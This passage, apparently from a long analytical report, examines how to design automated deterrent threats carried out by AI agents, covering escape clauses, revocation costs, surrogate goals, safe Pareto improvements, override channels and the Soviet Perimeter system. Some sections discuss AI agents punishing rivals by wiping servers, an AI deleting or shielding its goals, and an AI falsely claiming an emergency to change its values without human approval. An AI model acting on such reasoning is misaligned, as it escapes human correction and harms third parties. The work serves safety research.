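Requiring confirmation from a second, independent source removes errors that affect only one sensor, but an opponent can silence that source. If the agent treats a lost connection as "not confirmed", an attacker who can cut the connection half the time halves the chance of being punished. If the agent treats it as "confirmed", any broken connection removes the safeguard. A compromise is to treat a lost connection as "not confirmed" for an hour, which gives engineers time to restore it, and as "confirmed" after that.

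A delay gives time to catch some errors, such as mistaking a test message for an attack, but it also helps real attackers, as a pause between strikes does. For example, each hour of delay might expose half of the remaining false alarms and give an attacker another 3% chance of escaping punishment.

| Delay | Chance of a false execution in a year | Deterrence margin | Yearly loss at 98% compliance |
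|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3% | 92 | 5.0 |
| 1 hour | 1.5% | 91 | 3.5 |
| 3 hours | 0.4% | 86 | 2.3 |
| 6 hours | 0.05% | 79 | 1.8 |
| 24 hours | almost 0 | 46 | 1.1 |

A three-hour wait removes most of the false executions and reduces the margin by only six points. Longer waits catch few additional errors, while the attacker's chances keep growing. The loss in the bottom row is too low, since compliance would be unlikely to stay at 98% with half the deterrence.

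An expiry date prevents a threat from outlasting the conditions its designer had in mind. It limits how long people are exposed to the trigger but does not make the trigger more accurate. The target's obvious way to exploit the date is to wait for it. The principal can prevent this by renewing the threat well before it expires, although each renewal gives the target another chance to lobby against it.

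Cancellation after a notice period avoids some of this trouble. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, observe that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the SALT agreements on strategic arms and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles contain no clause for temporary escape. Some of these treaties let a country withdraw after giving notice, and some have fixed time limits. A principal could keep the right to cancel a threat with six months' notice. Someone who attacked today would still be punished, because the punishment would arrive long before the cancellation took effect. For the same reason, cancellation cannot stop a false execution that is already under way.

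### Letting the principal pay to withdraw

A principal could also keep the right to stop any execution by paying a revocation cost. A flat price does not separate false triggers from real ones. If every execution costs the principal 100, it will always pay 80 to avoid one and never pay 120. A price is useful when some executions would be much worse for the principal than others. If wiping the rival's servers would also shut down a hospital, at a cost to the principal of 2,000, the principal would pay 500 to stop that execution but would let the ordinary ones proceed.

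The designer can make the price of stopping an execution depend on whether the alarm was real by requiring a deposit, which the principal gets back if investigators later find that the alarm was false. Suppose the deposit is 150 and the principal loses 100 if the execution goes ahead. Its expected loss from stopping the execution is 150 times the probability that the alarm was real, so it will stop the execution only if it thinks that probability is below two thirds. The principal now has a reason to find out whether the alarm was real, which it did not have when executions after real and false alarms hurt it equally.

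The target can undermine this by contributing to the deposit. The two sides would lose a total of 200 if the threat were executed, so after a real attack they could split a forfeit of 150 and both lose less. If such side deals are possible, the designer has to set the deposit against their combined loss, and restoring the two-thirds threshold takes a deposit of 300.

The forfeited money also must not go to the target. In trade, compensation goes to the country harmed by the escape. But a target already benefits when the agent fails to punish it, so paying it as well would reward the transgression.

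### How high the price should be

The trade models show why the penalty for using an escape clause can be too high as well as too low. Rosendorff and Milner study two governments that have agreed to keep trade barriers low. In each period, a government may come under unexpected pressure to protect an industry, and neither knows how strong that pressure will be in future. A government can keep the agreement, break it, or use an escape clause. If it uses the clause, it raises its barriers for one period, incurs a penalty *k*, and then returns to cooperation without retaliation. If it breaks the agreement instead, cooperation ends for good.

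Suppose protection is worth 1 to a government in a normal year and 8 in a bad one, and future cooperation is worth 7. If the penalty for using the escape clause is 0.5, the government uses the clause every year and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is 5, the government complies in normal years, uses the clause and accepts the penalty in bad years, and then complies again. If the penalty is 20, it leaves the agreement in a bad year, because it gains 8 and loses only 7.

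Rosendorff and Milner use *K* (unrelated to the *K* in the running example) for the highest penalty a government would still pay. They prove that some agreement with an escape clause is always at least as good for both sides as one without. Each government pays the penalty to preserve its reputation, so no outside authority has to collect it. The institution only checks that a government has paid and tells the others.

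The record of the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, is broadly consistent with this. Governments that used its main escape clause had to compensate the exporters they hurt or face retaliation. They invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used the antidumping rules, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times after 1970. In the Uruguay Round, governments tried to shift use back to the main clause by banning one of the less demanding alternatives and suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years of each use.

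The main clause also required stronger proof of harm, so price was not the only difference. Even so, a designer should expect people to use the cheapest exit available. Carefully setting a price for withdrawal achieves little if the principal can get the same result free by reporting a sensor fault.

The case for a moderate penalty applies only partly to threats. If the penalty for using a trade agreement's escape clause is too high, a government can abandon the agreement. A principal cannot withdraw from its agent's threat this way, so if the penalty for stopping the agent is too high, the agent carries out the threat even when the principal no longer wants it to.

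### Finite revocation costs in bargaining

A finite revocation cost can strengthen an agent in a dispute over how to divide something. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, analyses a one-round version of the bargaining in his later paper. A side that concedes loses more the further it backs down, and both sides know these costs from the start.

Suppose each side loses one point for every point it concedes. In equilibrium, the first side can get anywhere from 33% to 67% of the total. If the first side instead loses three points per point conceded, while the other side still loses one, its range becomes 60% to 80%, which is narrower and better at both ends. If both sides lose nine points per point conceded, each gets between 47% and 53%, so neither gains an advantage.

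These bargainers always reach agreement because both sides know all the costs. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) models two sides that don't know, when they make their demands, what backing down will cost. If each side's cost is independently prohibitive with probability *q* and zero otherwise, there is always an equilibrium in which they fail to agree with probability *q*², which is 16% when *q* is 40%. If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure.

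The risk can disappear if the cost of revoking a commitment may take any value in a range and both sides can observe it almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. Excessive demands then backfire, as in Dutta's later model, because they make the other side less willing to concede. Dutta shows that disagreement cannot occur in the limit if both sides face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are sufficiently likely. A graded, visible revocation cost may therefore be safer than a device that binds either completely or not at all.

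His example of a visible penalty for backing down is the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare, who demanded his own version of an anti-corruption bill. At first, nobody knew how the public would react. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare would lose a lot of support by backing down, and that the government would lose less, and the government gave in.

Even a commitment device that seldom binds can affect the outcome. On 15 May 2015, the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour rules. On 13 July he accepted terms that broke nearly all his "red lines" in return for an €86 billion rescue. Tatur asks in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* why negotiators make such statements when most observers expect them to give way.

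In his model, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and try to commit to it, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability. A side whose attempt fails can still insist on its price or compromise. Insisting risks losing the sale, because the other side may really be bound. That small risk is enough to make each side accept a slightly worse price. If the seller's attempt is twice as likely to succeed as the buyer's, and the two sides are otherwise equal and indifferent to risk, the seller gets about two thirds of the gains from trade, even when both attempts almost always fail.

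Weak commitments work here because the compromise is small compared with what a side could lose by insisting. They also deter when the temptation is small. The loose exception in the running example leaves a margin of 9, which would stop a rival from probing the servers for a gain of 5 but not from stealing data worth 50. Tatur also points out that a contract may be a weak commitment because its signatory will probably find a valid reason to escape it. A designer who adds several exceptions should therefore count how many justified executions they stop in total.

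### Cancellation by both parties

An escape clause that lets the agent's principal and the target jointly cancel an execution stops justified executions as well as false ones, because both parties want to avoid an execution even after a real transgression. If each would lose 100, they can agree to cancel at no charge, and the target will expect this before it transgresses.

When the execution would hurt the target more than the threatener, the threatener can charge for agreeing to cancel it. Suppose the threatener would lose 20 and the target 100. If they share the savings equally, the target pays 40 and each is 60 better off than with the execution. A transgressor now expects to pay 40, which preserves some deterrence. But an innocent target would pay the same after a false trigger. Because the threatener would profit from the error, it would have no reason to repair a faulty sensor and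 some reason to tamper with one.

Joint cancellation is safer before any trigger has fired, when two rivals may simply want to end their mutual threats. After a trigger has fired, cancellation should require both rivals' signatures and evidence that the trigger was false.

### A ruling by a third party

A third party can correct errors that no sensor would detect, such as mistaking a security researcher's probe for the start of an attack. It should have to answer a narrow factual question by a fixed deadline. Under American law on escape from trade commitments, a commission investigates whether imports have seriously injured an industry, but even if it finds that they have, the president decides whether to grant protection. The 92 cases between 1975 and 1990 led to protection for 13 industries. In a deterrent threat, a second decision like the president's would bring back the discretion that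 the commitment was meant to remove.

A guilty target can try to intimidate or bribe the arbitrator, and it could offer almost 100, the amount it stands to lose. If no ruling by the deadline means no punishment, the target will also stall by raising one objection after another. If punishment goes ahead without a ruling, an opponent who wants a false execution can try to delay the arbitrator past the deadline. The designer has to decide which risk is less harmful. In the running example, false executions harm the threatener much more than missed ones, which favours no punishment by default, provided that the target cannot easily cause the delay.

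### The override in monetary policy

Central banking offers a model of an override that influences behaviour even when nobody uses it. Governments are tempted to create surprise inflation because it temporarily raises output. The public learns to expect this, so inflation ends up higher with no gain in output. A government can avoid the problem by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but such a banker will respond too little to an economic shock.

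Lohmann solves this in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy: Credibility versus Flexibility* (1992) by letting the government dismiss the banker, but with a penalty for doing so. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth the penalty, so the banker keeps inflation low. When a shock is extreme, the threat of dismissal forces the banker to accommodate it.

Geraats (2007), in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, gives a version in which the government can overrule the bank at a cost *C*. The government's loss from inflation it does not want is half the square of the gap, so it leaves the bank alone if

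½ × (bank's inflation − government's preferred inflation)² ≤ *C*

Suppose the government prefers 5% inflation and the bank prefers 2%. If *C* is 2, the government tolerates a gap of up to two percentage points, so the bank chooses 3% to avoid an override. If *C* is 4.5, the bank can choose 2%. If *C* is 0.5, it has to choose 4%. The government doesn't override the bank in any of these cases, but the possibility of an override keeps inflation above 2% when *C* is 2 or 0.5.

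A central bank can avoid being overridden by moving part of the way toward the policy the government wants. An agent with a single fixed punishment cannot compromise like this, so its principal would override it whenever the penalty for doing so was smaller than the harm from carrying out the punishment. The analogy also requires the penalty for overriding to be exactly right. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, find it implausible that a government could choose both that penalty and the banker's preferences so precisely. People must also believe that the government would step in during a real crisis and stay out otherwise.

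In practice, the conditions are vague. Mihov and Sibert cite the British Treasury's power to instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". They warn that, because nobody can define such circumstances precisely, an opportunistic government may claim them too early. An AI agent's principal would be tempted to do the same whenever it was about to lose 100 from the agent carrying out its threat.

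### Does every exit invite pressure?

Critics of escape clauses can argue that once a clause exists, people will try to trigger it. Currency crises are an example. *When are Fixed Exchange Rates Really Fixed?* (Velasco, 1996) describes a government with a middling level of debt that devalues its currency if speculators attack it but not otherwise. An attack can therefore succeed just because speculators expect it to. If debt is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which the government does not devalue.

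*Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* makes a related criticism of trade models, most of which treat political pressure as an outside shock even though interest groups also respond to the agreement's rules, including its escape clause. The target of a threat may likewise respond to the threat's exceptions. If an exception stops 10% of justified executions in tests, the share may be much higher once the target has studied the exception and planned its attacks to fit it.

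The share of justified executions that an exception can stop before deterrence fails depends on how much the target could gain by defying the threat. In the running example, the limit is about 36% if the target can never gain more than 60, and about 15% if it could gain 80. A designer should therefore estimate the share an exception would stop by asking skilled attackers to abuse it, not by running it on past alarms.

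Pressure works best on someone who can change their mind, so a target gains nothing by pleading with a principal if the exception depends only on a monitor that the principal does not control. The target may then attack the monitor, though. Another defence is to hide the agent's evidence from the principal. Geraats finds that a government is more reluctant to overrule its central bank when it cannot see the economic shocks the bank faces, because it cannot tell whether a surprising policy reflects the bank's aims or the state of the economy. But a principal who cannot see the agent's evidence is also less able to recognise a false trigger and correct the error.

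Removing the escape clause avoids the pressure, but the agent may again carry out the threat by mistake, the risk that made the commitment not worth having. If a designer cannot write an escape clause that withstands abuse, the remaining choices are to improve the trigger, reduce the damage done when the threat is carried out, or not make the threat.

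## Making a carried-out threat less harmful

A designer can limit the harm from false triggers by choosing a smaller punishment, but halving the target's loss also halves the deterrence margin. Some researchers propose avoiding this trade-off by having the agents bargain as if carrying out a threat were just as destructive as before, while their principals lose much less when it happens.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. It is "safe" because the parties don't have to predict who would have won, or agree on what would be fair. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the term in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* and illustrated it with a dispute between two imaginary countries.

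### The demand game

Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, whose judgement it trusts more than its own. The commission chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Aliceland's payoffs come first:

| | B: army, demand | B: army, refrain | B: no army, demand | B: no army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
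| **A: army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A: army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A: no army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **A: no army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both commissions will raise one. This leaves a game of chicken in the top left corner. If both demand the desert, they fight a war and get −3 each.

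The parliaments can avoid the war by changing their instructions. Each tells its commission to choose only between the two options without an army, and to treat a double demand as if it were worth −3, although it is worth 1 to each country. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. Without this condition, a country could keep its army, take 5 and leave the other with −5.

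| | Original payoffs | Payoffs the commissions now act on | What the countries now get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions now play a game with the same payoffs as before but different labels for the options. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that agents play two such equivalent games in the same way, and that removing options that are always worse doesn't change how they play. If the commissions would have gone to war, they now both make demands without armies and nobody fights. Aliceland still wins the desert if it would have won it in the original game.

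For example, if each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, war breaks out in one case in 16. Each country then averages 0.75 under the original instructions and 1 under the new ones. The parliaments don't need this estimate, because no other pattern of play would make either of them worse off.

However, the commissions must actually act on the −3. Demanding without an army is always better than refraining under the countries' true payoffs, so a commission that followed those payoffs instead of its instructions would demand every time. A country that would have won 2 would then get only 1. Parliaments could tie the commissioners' pay to the altered numbers, and the developer of an AI agent could try to build them into the agent's goals.

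### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a harmless substitute that a principal makes its agent care about, so that others threaten the substitute instead of something the principal values. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. The name comes from Baumann's 2017 post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In his example, Alice fears death threats, so she makes herself care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, he makes a sphere instead of committing murder.

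To apply this to deterrence, suppose company A's agent will wipe company B's servers if B attacks. B sets up some empty servers and has its agent treat losing them as being as bad as losing the real ones. A then commits its agent to wiping the empty servers instead. B's agent still counts the threat being carried out as a loss of 100, so the deterrence margin is unchanged, but B itself loses almost nothing if A's trigger misfires.

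This works only if B's agent decides whether to attack. If B's managers decide, the threat won't deter them, because they know the servers are empty. A substitute also fails when the punishment is meant to disable the attacker, since wiping empty servers leaves B able to attack again.

### How much error the threatener can then afford

The acceptable rate of false triggers depends on whose losses are reduced. Suppose A still loses 100 when the threat is carried out, but B now loses nothing. In the running example with 98% compliance, a regulator who counts both sides' losses could previously accept no false triggers, but would now accept a rate of up to 1.9% a year, the same limit as the threatener's.

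If the substitute also reduces *K*, the threatener's cost, its own limit rises steeply:

| Threatener's real cost of an execution | Compliance needed with a perfect trigger | Limit on *f* at 98% compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 93% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 86% | 17% |
| 10 | 80% | 37% |

The trigger is no more accurate in the bottom row than in the top, and the two sides have not agreed on how to divide anything. But the highest limits are too generous, because at 37% the deterrence margin is only 58 and many targets would stop complying.

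A surrogate goal that only the target adopts will usually leave *K* unchanged. Baumann argues that the substitute should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If threats became less attractive, threateners might punish the target for adopting it, and if they became more attractive, there would be more threats. Both problems are avoided if carrying out the substitute threat is as bad for the threatener as carrying out the original. To reduce *K* as well, the two sides need an agreement like the parliaments', in which both sides' agents keep acting as if a clash were very damaging.

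### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money exactly as they responded to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend a certain sum on spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the alternative version, it threatens to burn the same sum of its own money.

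The simplest method was a prompt explaining the surrogate goal. Another was to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples. A third split the task into three separate prompts. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and finally responded to the translation. The last prompt left out the original threat, so the model could not refuse more often on the grounds that burning money was harmless.

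Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses best, the three-step method was nearly as good, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models.

The experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are all old models now. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threats. The models could only give in or not, whereas a real target might also call the police or run its own advertisements. No threatener took part, so the experiment couldn't test whether one would choose to threaten the substitute.

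### Will the other side accept the substitute?

A threatener will aim at the substitute only if it believes the target's agent cares about it. Baumann points out that once Alice has her new goal, she has a reason to keep it secret, since publicising it invites threats. He suggests announcing the change beforehand, or building the goal into an AI system from the start. If the threatener thinks the goal is a ruse, it threatens what Alice originally cared about, and she is no worse off than before.

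Even if the threatener believes the agent has the substitute goal, it has no reason to threaten that goal instead of the original if both threats work equally well. The target could make its agent care slightly more about the substitute, which gives the threatener a small reward for switching. It could also make the agent less willing to give in to threats against the original goal, but Oesterheld and colleagues warn that this changes how the agent responds to threateners who overlook the substitute.

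A threatener could also threaten both the substitute and the thing it stands in for. Baumann therefore prefers a substitute that can grow, such as a sphere that is worse the larger it is. Anyone who wants to make a bigger threat can then threaten to make a bigger sphere. Equivalence is harder to maintain when several targets share the thing at risk. If three companies use the same servers, a threat to wipe them pressures all three, but a threat to one company's substitute pressures only that company.

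In a later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds the problem of private information. The two sides may not know how attractive a threat against the substitute is compared with one against the original, so they can't be sure the substitute is neutral.

Baumann discusses a different objection, raised by Yudkowsky. An agent that now cares about platinum spheres has a reason to protect them with a second substitute goal, or to delete the goal so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann proposes committing the agent to keeping its new goals, though he concedes that it isn't clear how. An irrevocable commitment could do this, but it would also stop the principal from correcting a badly chosen substitute.

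### Cheaper conflict and bolder demands

If fights do less damage, principals may take more risks. A substitute that cuts the harm of a fight from 100 to 20 does not reduce total harm if fights become five times as common. The other side can foresee this and may refuse to take part.

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests two conditions that might reassure an agent's counterpart. Under participation independence, the agent makes the same demands whether or not the counterpart joins the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demands it would have made had it known from the start that the counterpart would not join. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% had it not expected a substitute to make conflict less harmful, meets only the first condition. The Center has not settled whether the second is necessary.

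The second condition matters more for irrevocable threats. Once a principal knows it will lose only 10 when a threat is carried out, it may commit its agent to threats it would never have made if it stood to lose 100. If the target then drops its surrogate goal, or turns out never to have had one, those threats will hit real servers.

### When one side could refuse

By definition, a safe Pareto improvement leaves everyone at least as well off if everyone adopts it, but a party may still choose not to. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study agents whose programs can read each other's code. A "renegotiation program" first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original strategies. If the result is wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement, they carry out that improvement instead.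 Otherwise, they follow their original strategies.

In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one assistant's principal and 1 to the other's, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Two renegotiation programs could agree beforehand to fall back on the third slot in that case.

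Neither side loses bargaining power by offering this, because the fallback gives the other side no more than it would have got by conceding completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each party prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least this far. Because the guarantee covers both sides, it also partly settles which of several possible improvements to choose, a question that could otherwise lead the parties to fight again.

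The same method could prevent the use of a doomsday device. In the Center's example, one AI demands 50% of the influence over a successor's values, and another demands 80% and threatens to use such a device if refused. Both programs keep their demands but agree that if the demands clash, they will compete for control without the device. Or they could simulate the war and honour the result.

The proof assumes that the programs can read each other exactly, that both sides commit independently, and that neither expects to be punished for offering to renegotiate. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because an agent that doesn't take part might demand more from anyone known to offer a fallback. The Center replies that an agent can withhold the fallback from anyone who demands more, which removes the reason to do so. But it adds that one published version offers the fallback unconditionally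 and needs to be fixed.

Sometimes one side can make both better off by acting alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource, which the second guards because the first would otherwise steal it. If the first robot's owner binds that robot not to steal, the second no longer needs to guard the resource, and both owners gain.

### The 2026 research agenda

In April 2026, the Center published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. The Center expects advanced AIs to use them by default, but worries that hasty commitments could rule them out first, for example if two AIs have each locked in a demand for 60%. An AI may have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment, because whoever sets its demands before then would know that the threats will be harmless. The order matters even more when a threat is irrevocable, because a program that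 can only wipe the real servers will still wipe them if its target later sets up empty ones.

A well-meant safety rule can have the same effect. If developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, it can't adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency when it can't reach a human. The Center suggests an exception for that case, but designers should be wary of it because an AI with other reasons to change its values could claim such an emergency.

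The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out these improvements, study when agents would choose to take part in them, and prepare AI assistants to help with the research. It reports that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject. A follow-up, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), sets out how to begin the tests. The Center estimates that the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time researchers work in the field.

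Some of the newest theoretical work concerns what the parties need to be able to promise. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers improvements that rely only on commitments whose breach others can detect afterwards, such as disarmament. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments. In one version of chicken, each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5.

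The drivers write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and bind themselves to act on the result. If both write "dare", they swerve instead and together pay an outsider 24, which leaves each of them with −9, as if they had crashed. They sell the right to this payment beforehand and share the price. If each writes "dare" one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Their incentives are unchanged, but a clash now transfers money to the outsider instead of wrecking cars.

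Sauerberg and Oesterheld also searched for safe Pareto improvements in 50,000 randomly generated games of each of several sizes. These improvements were substantially more common when the two sides could pay each other than under earlier methods, but choosing among them tended to be harder. Random payoffs are a weak guide to how often such improvements exist in real disputes, and the method requires that both sides can enforce the payments.

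## Providing hotlines and override channels

Surrogate goals can make a mistaken punishment less harmful, but many threats will still do real damage when an agent carries them out. Hotlines and override channels are two ways people can try to prevent mistaken punishments. A hotline is a communication link that adversaries use to correct misreadings during a crisis. An override channel belongs to one side only and lets an authorised person stop that side's agent after the trigger has fired.

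Suppose company A's agent mistakes a routine backup by company B for an attack. B's engineers can explain the backup to A's engineers over a hotline, but the explanation doesn't stop the agent. A's engineers can stop it through an override channel once they know the alarm is false, and B is often best placed to tell them. If nobody can stop the agent, the hotline only lets A's engineers know that a mistake is under way.

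Strictly speaking, an agent with an override channel is not irrevocably committed. The channel works like an escape clause in which a person, instead of a program, judges the evidence. A person may recognise an error that no designer foresaw, but may also stop a justified punishment to avoid its consequences.

### What each channel needs

| | Hotline | Override channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Messages arrive, and staff understand them, before the punishment starts | The operator can assess the alarm and act before the punishment starts |
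| **Independent information** | The sender can supply evidence that the receiver can check | The operator can see evidence that did not come through the trigger |
| **Authority** | Staff on each side can speak for whoever controls its agent | The operator can stop the agent without waiting for a superior |
| **Authentication** | Each side can recognise an impostor | The agent obeys genuine stop orders and rejects forged ones |
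| **Survival** | The link still works during an attack | The operator, the link and the stop command all outlast the attack |

If an override has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of these five conditions, it has about a 59% chance of working.

Systems that transmit orders quickly can give people more time to think. According to Varfolomei Korobushin, who was responsible for control systems in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, Soviet commanders treated an attack as confirmed once radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first impact (Hines, *Interview with Colonel General Korobushin*, 1992). The leaders could spend more than 10 of those minutes deciding, because their order took only 13 seconds to reach every launch site.

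Staff may disable a safeguard that gets in their way. According to *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), the American defense secretary Robert McNamara ordered numerical locks on every nuclear weapon in 1962 to prevent unauthorised launches. Strategic Air Command found the locks irritating and set all the codes to strings of zeros. The Defense Department did not find out until 1977.

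Authority can also be split between several people. According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), the Russian president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff each have a portable terminal, and permission to use nuclear weapons requires codes from at least two of them. Such a rule makes a strike harder to start but would also make it harder to stop.

Suppose three officers each have a key that can stop an agent. Each officer is available 80% of the time, and there is a 2% chance that an intruder has stolen each key. If one key is enough, a genuine stop order gets through 99% of the time, but an intruder can forge one 6% of the time. If the agent requires two keys, the figures are about 90% and 0.1%. A designer who worries more about mistaken punishments than about forged orders should require only one key.

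### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet system Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, is the nearest thing to a real doomsday machine. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build it, described the steps to Thompson:

1. A high official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it is mostly dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
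3. If they find any, the system checks whether it still has a communication link to the General Staff's war room. If it does, and there are no further signs of attack for a period of probably 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down, because surviving leaders can order retaliation themselves.
4. If the link is dead, the system gives launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. If the people in the bunker decide to launch, command missiles take off and radio launch orders to the remaining weapons.

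In this account, a false launch requires several things to go wrong at once. An earthquake might set off the seismic sensors, but it would not produce radiation, and the General Staff would probably still be in contact. When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin answered that the system was not on and was only for crises.

Switching a system on only when necessary can greatly reduce the risk. If a trigger left on all year has a 3% chance of misfiring, having it on for only two weeks a year cuts that chance to about 0.1%. The benefit is smaller if misfires are more likely in a crisis. An attack without warning may also come before anyone has switched the system on.

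Perimeter's builders and experts disagree about whether a person made the final decision. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. He wrote that a small team carried out certain mechanical procedures and the rest was fully automated. Korobushin likewise said that nobody needed to push a button.

Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist who said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, contradicted this in an interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). He said that Marshal Akhromeyev, who became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, had rejected the design, and that it "was never realized". General Korobushin himself had advised Akhromeyev to reject it.

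Sources also differ on when Perimeter entered service. Thompson gives 1985, while Ryabikhin gives 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry's website. Blair describes a test on 13 November 1984, in which a command rocket relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to Kamchatka. In 2011 the commander of Russia's rocket forces confirmed that Perimeter was still on duty.

The command rockets almost certainly existed, since American intelligence tracked the 1984 test. A fully automatic trigger is much more doubtful. Yarynich said the high command had rejected several such designs before 1985, which fits Surikov's account. Korobushin may have been describing one of those designs. Even the sensors are uncertain. Russian Defense Policy, a specialist blog, reports that some people say the designers considered sensors and link monitors but never included them.

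The United States gave people the authority to retaliate instead. Blair writes that military commanders could order a nuclear response if they lost contact with the national leadership and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Airborne crews could also launch missiles if the ground command centres were destroyed.

### What Perimeter's secrecy did to deterrence

Perimeter could not deter American leaders who had never heard of it. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he hadn't, and the Soviet military did not tell even its own lead arms negotiator. The Independent reported that other specialists thought Blair's 1993 account unlikely but not impossible. The secret parts of the wider system that included Perimeter seem unlikely to have deterred an American attack, although a Russian article quoted by Russian Defense Policy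 calls that system one of the most important factors deterring one.

Thompson writes that Soviet officials kept Perimeter secret because they feared that the United States would learn how to disable it, and because they wanted it mainly to restrain their own side. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact. With Perimeter on, leaders who received an ambiguous warning could wait for actual explosions, because retaliation would follow even if they died.

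This is a good argument for automatic retaliation, because a leader who trusts the system has less reason to act on a false alarm. It isn't clear that Soviet leaders trusted theirs. Surikov said knowledgeable officials doubted the country could absorb an attack and respond effectively. Korobushin said the main aim had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches.

An owner can keep the system secret if they only want to be able to wait, but they have to reveal it if they also want to deter an enemy. The United States, for example, told the Soviet Union about its airborne command posts.

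### An override that nobody used

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British plane. Its operators had about a minute to override it but did not.

According to the British military inquiry published in 2004, the Patriot had classified the plane, a Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had an incomplete picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

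The crew had the authority and a working way to stop the launch, but they lacked independent information and had little time to look for any. They also thought the missile was coming for them, so waiting seemed more dangerous than firing. The operator of an agent that punishes after a transgression would not usually face this pressure, so a longer pause is easier to justify.

Ignoring a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship *USS Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

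### How cadets responded to wrong advice

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group had attended university and was 25 or younger.

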